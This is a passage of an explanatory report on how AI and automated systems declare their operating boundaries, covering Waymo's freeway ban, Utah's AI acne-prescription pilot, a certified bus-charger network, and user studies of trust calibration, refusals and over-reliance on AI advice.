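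In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for aviation in response to the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements, which include Articles 13 and 15. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes this as the first step. A second proposal is planned for 2026 to build the specifications into the rules for each part of aviation.

### Waymo's freeways

Driverless cars in California operate inside a declared boundary that nobody has proved safe. An official map of the robotaxi company Waymo's design domain in Northern California shades the permitted areas. Before the state enlarged the permitted areas in November 2025, the cars had to stay on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose in the north, and mainly within Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo also began offering freeway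 trips in the state that month.

Waymo's cars had repeated problems in the freeway part of the boundary. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides because its cars had trouble with construction zones. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a federal recall report in June described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. Waymo gradually resumed the rides from late July. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in other states too.

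City service continued, at more than half a million rides a week. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's figures that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries. Waymo also said that the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV's order is compatible with all of these figures, because an average over every mile gives little information about closed work zones, which make up a tiny share of the miles. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, adds that Waymo's software keeps changing, so many of those miles were driven by earlier versions.

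The declared boundary let the regulator remove one part of the service and leave the rest running. New rules made this kind of order easier by letting the California DMV restrict a maker's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

However, "no freeways" only roughly matches the boundary the regulator needs, because city streets have construction zones too. A map approved in advance cannot show a closure that begins later, so the car has to recognise the closure on its own. The DMV wants evidence that the car can do so reliably before it reopens the freeways. In emergencies, the new rules rely less on the car's perception. Local officials can send manufacturers an electronic "do not enter" zone, and manufacturers must direct their cars out of it within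 two minutes.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as *Becker's Hospital Review* reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

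Software can enforce the list of permitted drugs exactly. The list excludes acne drugs taken by mouth, such as isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects. This boundary limits the harm from a wrong answer, but it does not show that the answer is right. If the AI mistakes another skin condition for acne, it can still prescribe a permitted cream for the wrong disease.

The staged review can provide some of the missing evidence. If the first 100 patients are typical of later ones and the physician finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 3% at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without an error, it is below about 0.6%. A system that errs on 1% of patients would have a 37% chance of making no mistakes in the first 100, but less than a 1% chance of making none in all 500. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the second stage, although a patient may already be using the wrong cream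 when the physician reviews the case. These figures also assume that the physician notices every error.

### A model boundary statement

Neither California's map nor Utah's list comes with a proof. We can make a much stronger claim about a component that has few inputs and a reference to check it against. For example, a neural network in an electric bus's charger might replace a slow simulation that calculates the highest safe charging current from the battery's temperature, charge level and age.

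| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Region | Readings from 10 to 40 °C, 10% to 80% charge and 0 to 1,500 charging cycles, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| Distance | Maximum-coordinate distance; each true value may differ from its reading by up to 0.01, which is 0.3 °C, 0.7 percentage points of charge or 15 cycles |
| Claim | The network's current is within 3 amperes of the simulation's current for the true values; the charger subtracts 3 amperes before use |
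| Evidence | A comparison at all 1,030,301 points of a grid, on the charger's own processor; proved limits on how fast the network and the simulation change between points |
| Assumptions | The simulation describes the battery correctly; the sensors stay within the stated error; the weights, software, processor and battery type stay the same |
| Run-time test | Six comparisons with the limits of the region; two temperature sensors must agree, though a fault shared by both would go unnoticed |
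| Coverage | 94% of readings from 40 buses in one city over a year, but 81% in January |
| Fallback | A fixed low current within the battery maker's rating, with no charging below 0 °C or above 50 °C; every bus can use it at once, but charging takes about six times as long |

A reader can check the 3 amperes. The grid has 101 values for each input, so every reading is within 0.005 of a grid point, and the true values are within 0.015 of the same point. The largest difference at any grid point is 0.8 amperes. The network and the simulation each change by at most 100 amperes per unit of distance, and rounding adds at most 0.01 amperes. The total is

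$$0.8+100\times0.005+100\times0.015+0.01=2.81$$

A critic can refute the claim by finding one reading in the region, and true values within 0.01 of it, for which the network and the simulation differ by more than 3 amperes. If a battery overheats even though the charger stayed below the simulation's limit, the claim about the network still stands. The error is then in the assumption that the simulation describes the battery, and whoever supplied the simulation is responsible for it.

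The maker may want to extend the region down to 0 °C to raise the January coverage. At the same spacing, this takes 34 more temperature values and 346,834 more grid points, as well as new limits on how fast the network and the simulation change in the cold. If the safe current changes faster there, the maker needs a finer grid or a wider tolerance for that part. Meanwhile, the buses can keep using the existing region.

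## How people respond when told a system's limits

A boundary statement like the one for the bus charger helps users only if they rely on the component more inside the boundary than outside it. In the user studies below, researchers gave people general warnings, confidence figures, refusals and partly hidden answers. None of the studies tested a formally certified boundary, so their results are only indirect evidence about how people would respond to one.

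### Calibrated trust and how to measure it

Suppose a component is right on all 60 cases inside its boundary and 20 of the 40 outside it, or 80 of 100 overall. A person working alone is right 70% of the time on both kinds of case. If the person always follows the component, they get 80 cases right, and if they never do, they get 70 on average. If they follow it inside the boundary and decide alone outside, they get $60+0.7\times40=88$ right on average. The goal is therefore calibrated trust, which means relying on the system more in cases where it is more reliable.

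In some studies, people rate their trust in a system. These ratings mean little until researchers compare them with the system's performance. A rating of 70 out of 100 is too high for a system that is right half the time and too low for one that is right 95% of the time.

Other studies count how often people's decisions agree with the system's answer, but some of that agreement is coincidence. In a yes-or-no task, a person who is right 78% of the time and a system that is right 80% of the time will agree on about 67% of cases even if the person ignores the system, assuming their errors are unrelated.

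The most informative measure is the share of the system's errors that people override. It has to be read alongside the share of correct answers that they follow, because someone who rejects every answer overrides every error.

### Warnings in advance and information about each case

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning beforehand improves trust calibration. They recruited 418 people in the UK to assess software that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. Each participant saw 15 cases from one of five sets. Each case consisted of a photograph, a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how well the photograph matched the training data, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy.

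Before the cases, each participant received one of five introductions:

- basic information without examples
- two examples of confident predictions
- two examples of unconfident predictions
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the prediction

The demonstration revealed that the software lacked local robustness, but it did not tell participants which of their 15 cases were affected.

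People who were told about a weakness in the software trusted its predictions more than those who received only basic information. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average case-by-case trust was 0.731, compared with 0.668. The gap of 0.063 was still 0.057 after the researchers adjusted for factors such as general willingness to trust AI. Perhaps openness about a weakness made the software seem more trustworthy, but the study did not test this explanation.

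The researchers then measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six measures of the software's performance, including its accuracy on the cases they had seen. The group that saw the demonstration differed significantly from the group given basic information on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. A general trust questionnaire after the task showed no reliable effect. Ventura and colleagues consider these results partial support for their hypothesis that disclosing limitations gives the best calibration, but they call the differences inconsistent.

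Higher trust ratings improve calibration only when people trust the software too little. An increase from 0.67 to 0.73 brings a person's trust closer to the software's accuracy if it is right on 80% of their cases, but further from it if it is right on 60%.

The set of cases explained, on average, about 31% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introduction added about 3%. The researchers conclude that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, but the way calibration is calculated could produce much of the case set's effect. If everyone rated every prediction 0.7, people whose cases had an accuracy of 70% would be perfectly calibrated and people whose cases had an accuracy of 50% would be off by 0.2, even though nobody had noticed any difference. The case set explained only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

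Information about the case at hand had clearer effects in the experiment reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). In it, 272 people in the US judged from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than \$80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and four groups received predictions from an AI that was correct for 32 of the 40 people being judged.

| What participants received | Correct decisions |
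|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy, and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. They were also the only groups whose average exceeded the AI's 80%, though by no more than one decision in 40.

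The researchers calculated the accuracy for similar people by training a decision tree to predict where the AI would err. Each branch ends in a group of people with similar details, and participants saw the AI's success rate for that group but not where the group's boundary lay. Each group is a region of inputs with a measured accuracy, much like an uncertified validity region.

The study deliberately included two kinds of AI error. For half the errors, the AI's confidence and its accuracy for similar people were both below 80%, which flagged the prediction as doubtful. For the other half, both figures were misleadingly high. The table shows how each kind of information multiplied the odds that people followed a prediction, compared with the group that saw only the prediction.

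| Prediction | With confidence | With accuracy for similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Wrong and flagged | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Wrong and not flagged | 2.8 | 1.9 |

People followed flagged errors less and unflagged errors more. If 75% of people would otherwise follow an error, multiplying the odds by 0.61 for flagged errors lowers the share to 65%, and multiplying them by 2.8 for unflagged errors raises it to 89%. Across all errors, showing people the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar people did not significantly change how often they followed it. Behzad and colleagues think accuracy for similar people calibrates trust slightly better, but the two did not differ significantly for either kind of error.

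If a proof shows only that the label stays constant across a validity region, the system can still give a wrong answer there, much like an unflagged error. Telling people that the input is "inside the certified region" might make them more likely to accept that answer.

### Learning where a system fails

Users who receive no information about individual cases have to learn from experience where a system errs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a game in which online workers checked objects on an assembly line for defects, with an AI recommending an answer. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off only if the AI was right more than 80% of the time on that kind of object.

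Marvin's errors followed a rule that the workers had to discover. In one game, it was wrong about small circles. One worker first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later realised that the colour didn't matter.

Workers earned more when a single rule described Marvin's errors, such as "red squares", than when they had to learn two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally earned less as the objects gained more visible features. Errors were also easier to learn when Marvin always failed on a certain kind of object than when it failed only most of the time. To filter out careless workers, the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter, which may also have removed people who tried to learn the rule and failed.

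Research on this question still seems thin. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little earlier work has compared different patterns of AI error.

If the result carries over to certified boundaries, users could easily learn the bus charger's boundary, since it consists of three ranges. They would find it very hard to learn a region made of thousands of balls, or one defined by whether a verifier succeeds on each input. In those cases, the software would have to tell them whether the current input is inside the region.

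Learning also requires feedback. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but their participants never saw the correct diagnoses. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' game learned the result of every decision. Doctors who wait months for a confirmed diagnosis are more like Ventura and colleagues' participants.

### Refusing, hedging and hiding

Users don't need to learn the boundary of a system that defers, but they may still dislike being refused. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes AVA, a research assistant that answers questions from a library of World Bank reports and cites the relevant pages. Before AVA answers, a separate model checks the draft against the evidence. If too few claims have support, the sources disagree or the evidence is too thin, AVA declines, gives a reason and suggests other questions.

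More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part in the study, which ran from May to August 2025. At first, AVA's library held about 50 reports, and AVA declined 40% to 70% of questions. In July, the researchers expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports without relaxing the standard of evidence. The rate then fell below 10% because AVA had more evidence to draw on.

In 20 interviews, most users welcomed AVA's refusals. One said "I don't know" was "half of the answer", because it showed where the evidence ran out. Another found the phrase rude, and a third said repeated refusals would send them to Google. Google would then be the fallback, and AVA's makers can't control its quality.

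Of 118 users who answered a final survey, 82% agreed that AVA's insights were accurate and trustworthy. Karnatak and colleagues describe this trust as calibrated, but they did not compare users' reliance on individual answers with the accuracy of those answers. Users valued the page citations highly but usually checked them only when a claim was surprising or involved numbers, so they could miss errors in other claims.

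The researchers also randomly chose 80% of registrants to get immediate access and made the rest wait. At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they said AI saved them. Only 11% of the first group and 22% of the second completed the final survey, so the comparison is weak. People who used AVA more than once reported saving more time than those who used it once, but they had chosen to come back, perhaps because it suited their work.

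The wording of a refusal or a warning can change how people respond. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) describes two experiments from 2024. Wester and colleagues found that people were less frustrated when a chatbot declined a request but offered a related topic than when it simply declined. Kim and colleagues found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance and helped people judge which answers were correct.

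Do and Geyer tested whether to show doubtful content at all. They asked 148 employees of their company to read AI-written biographies in which, on average, 43% of the facts were wrong. Each participant saw one of five versions. Participants could then check a Wikipedia page before judging whether a statement about the person was true.

| Version of the biography | Statements judged correctly | Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1 to 5) |
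|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 3.22 |
| Doubtful passages highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| Reliable passages highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| Doubtful passages removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| Doubtful passages made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

Removing doubtful content or making it vague led to significantly higher trust than any other version. These edits also led to significantly better judgements than highlighting the doubtful passages did, but not significantly better than leaving the text unchanged. The higher trust was justified, because the edited biographies contained fewer errors.

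These results show how well hiding works under the best conditions, because human annotators had identified the wrong facts and the researchers corrected the edited texts by hand. Software would miss some errors, and those would look as reliable as the rest of the text. The judgements are also an imperfect measure of reliance. If the researchers had removed a false statement from the biography, a participant who rejected that statement was not overriding the AI.

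### When an answer is always on offer

People who can get an answer from an AI are much less willing to say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong.

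| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded advice on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 2, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 3, with money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
| 4, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

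The fall from 44% to 3% is the largest in the five experiments, but the pattern was the same in all of them. With no money at stake, people with access to AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, and people without it answered 27.5% correctly. So the advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right on their own. Confidence averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it in the experiment that measured it.

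When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. These stakes made them ask for advice less often and answer more accurately when AI was available, but they still rarely declined. In the fourth experiment, people who saw the advice got 14% of the questions right and 79% wrong, and declined 7%. Under the payment rule, that is an average loss of about 39 cents over six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people without AI.

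The experiments do not show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions the model would get wrong. Several stronger models often answered most of the same questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues did not tell participants about the model's limits, and leave open whether doing so would help. They also did not test a model that declines to answer when it is unsure.

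Their results still matter for systems whose fallback is a person. If the system defers a case but shows the reviewer the component's uncertified answer, the reviewer may adopt that answer instead of investigating or admitting doubt. The fallback would then repeat many of the errors that deferral was supposed to prevent. Hiding the component's answer on deferred cases avoids this, but it also withholds an answer that is often right. Makers could test both designs by comparing reviewers' error rates on the same deferred cases.

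### How to test a certified boundary

Researchers could test these responses directly by giving four groups the same component and the same cases. The first group would see only the answers, and the second would also see a confidence figure. The third would see the word "certified" whenever the input lay inside the region, and the fourth would see the exact claim, such as "small changes to this image would not change the answer". The researchers would compare how often each group followed correct and wrong answers, inside and outside the region.

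The main difficulty in studying how people respond to errors inside a region is that a good region contains few of them. If the component were wrong on one in a thousand cases inside it, an experiment in which 272 people each saw 40 such cases would include only about 11 wrong answers. Researchers could include more errors by using a certificate that guarantees only a constant label and choosing cases where the label is constant but wrong. The certificate would still be true. If people who saw only the word "certified" accepted more of these errors than people who saw the exact claim, they probably read the word as a promise that the answer was correct.
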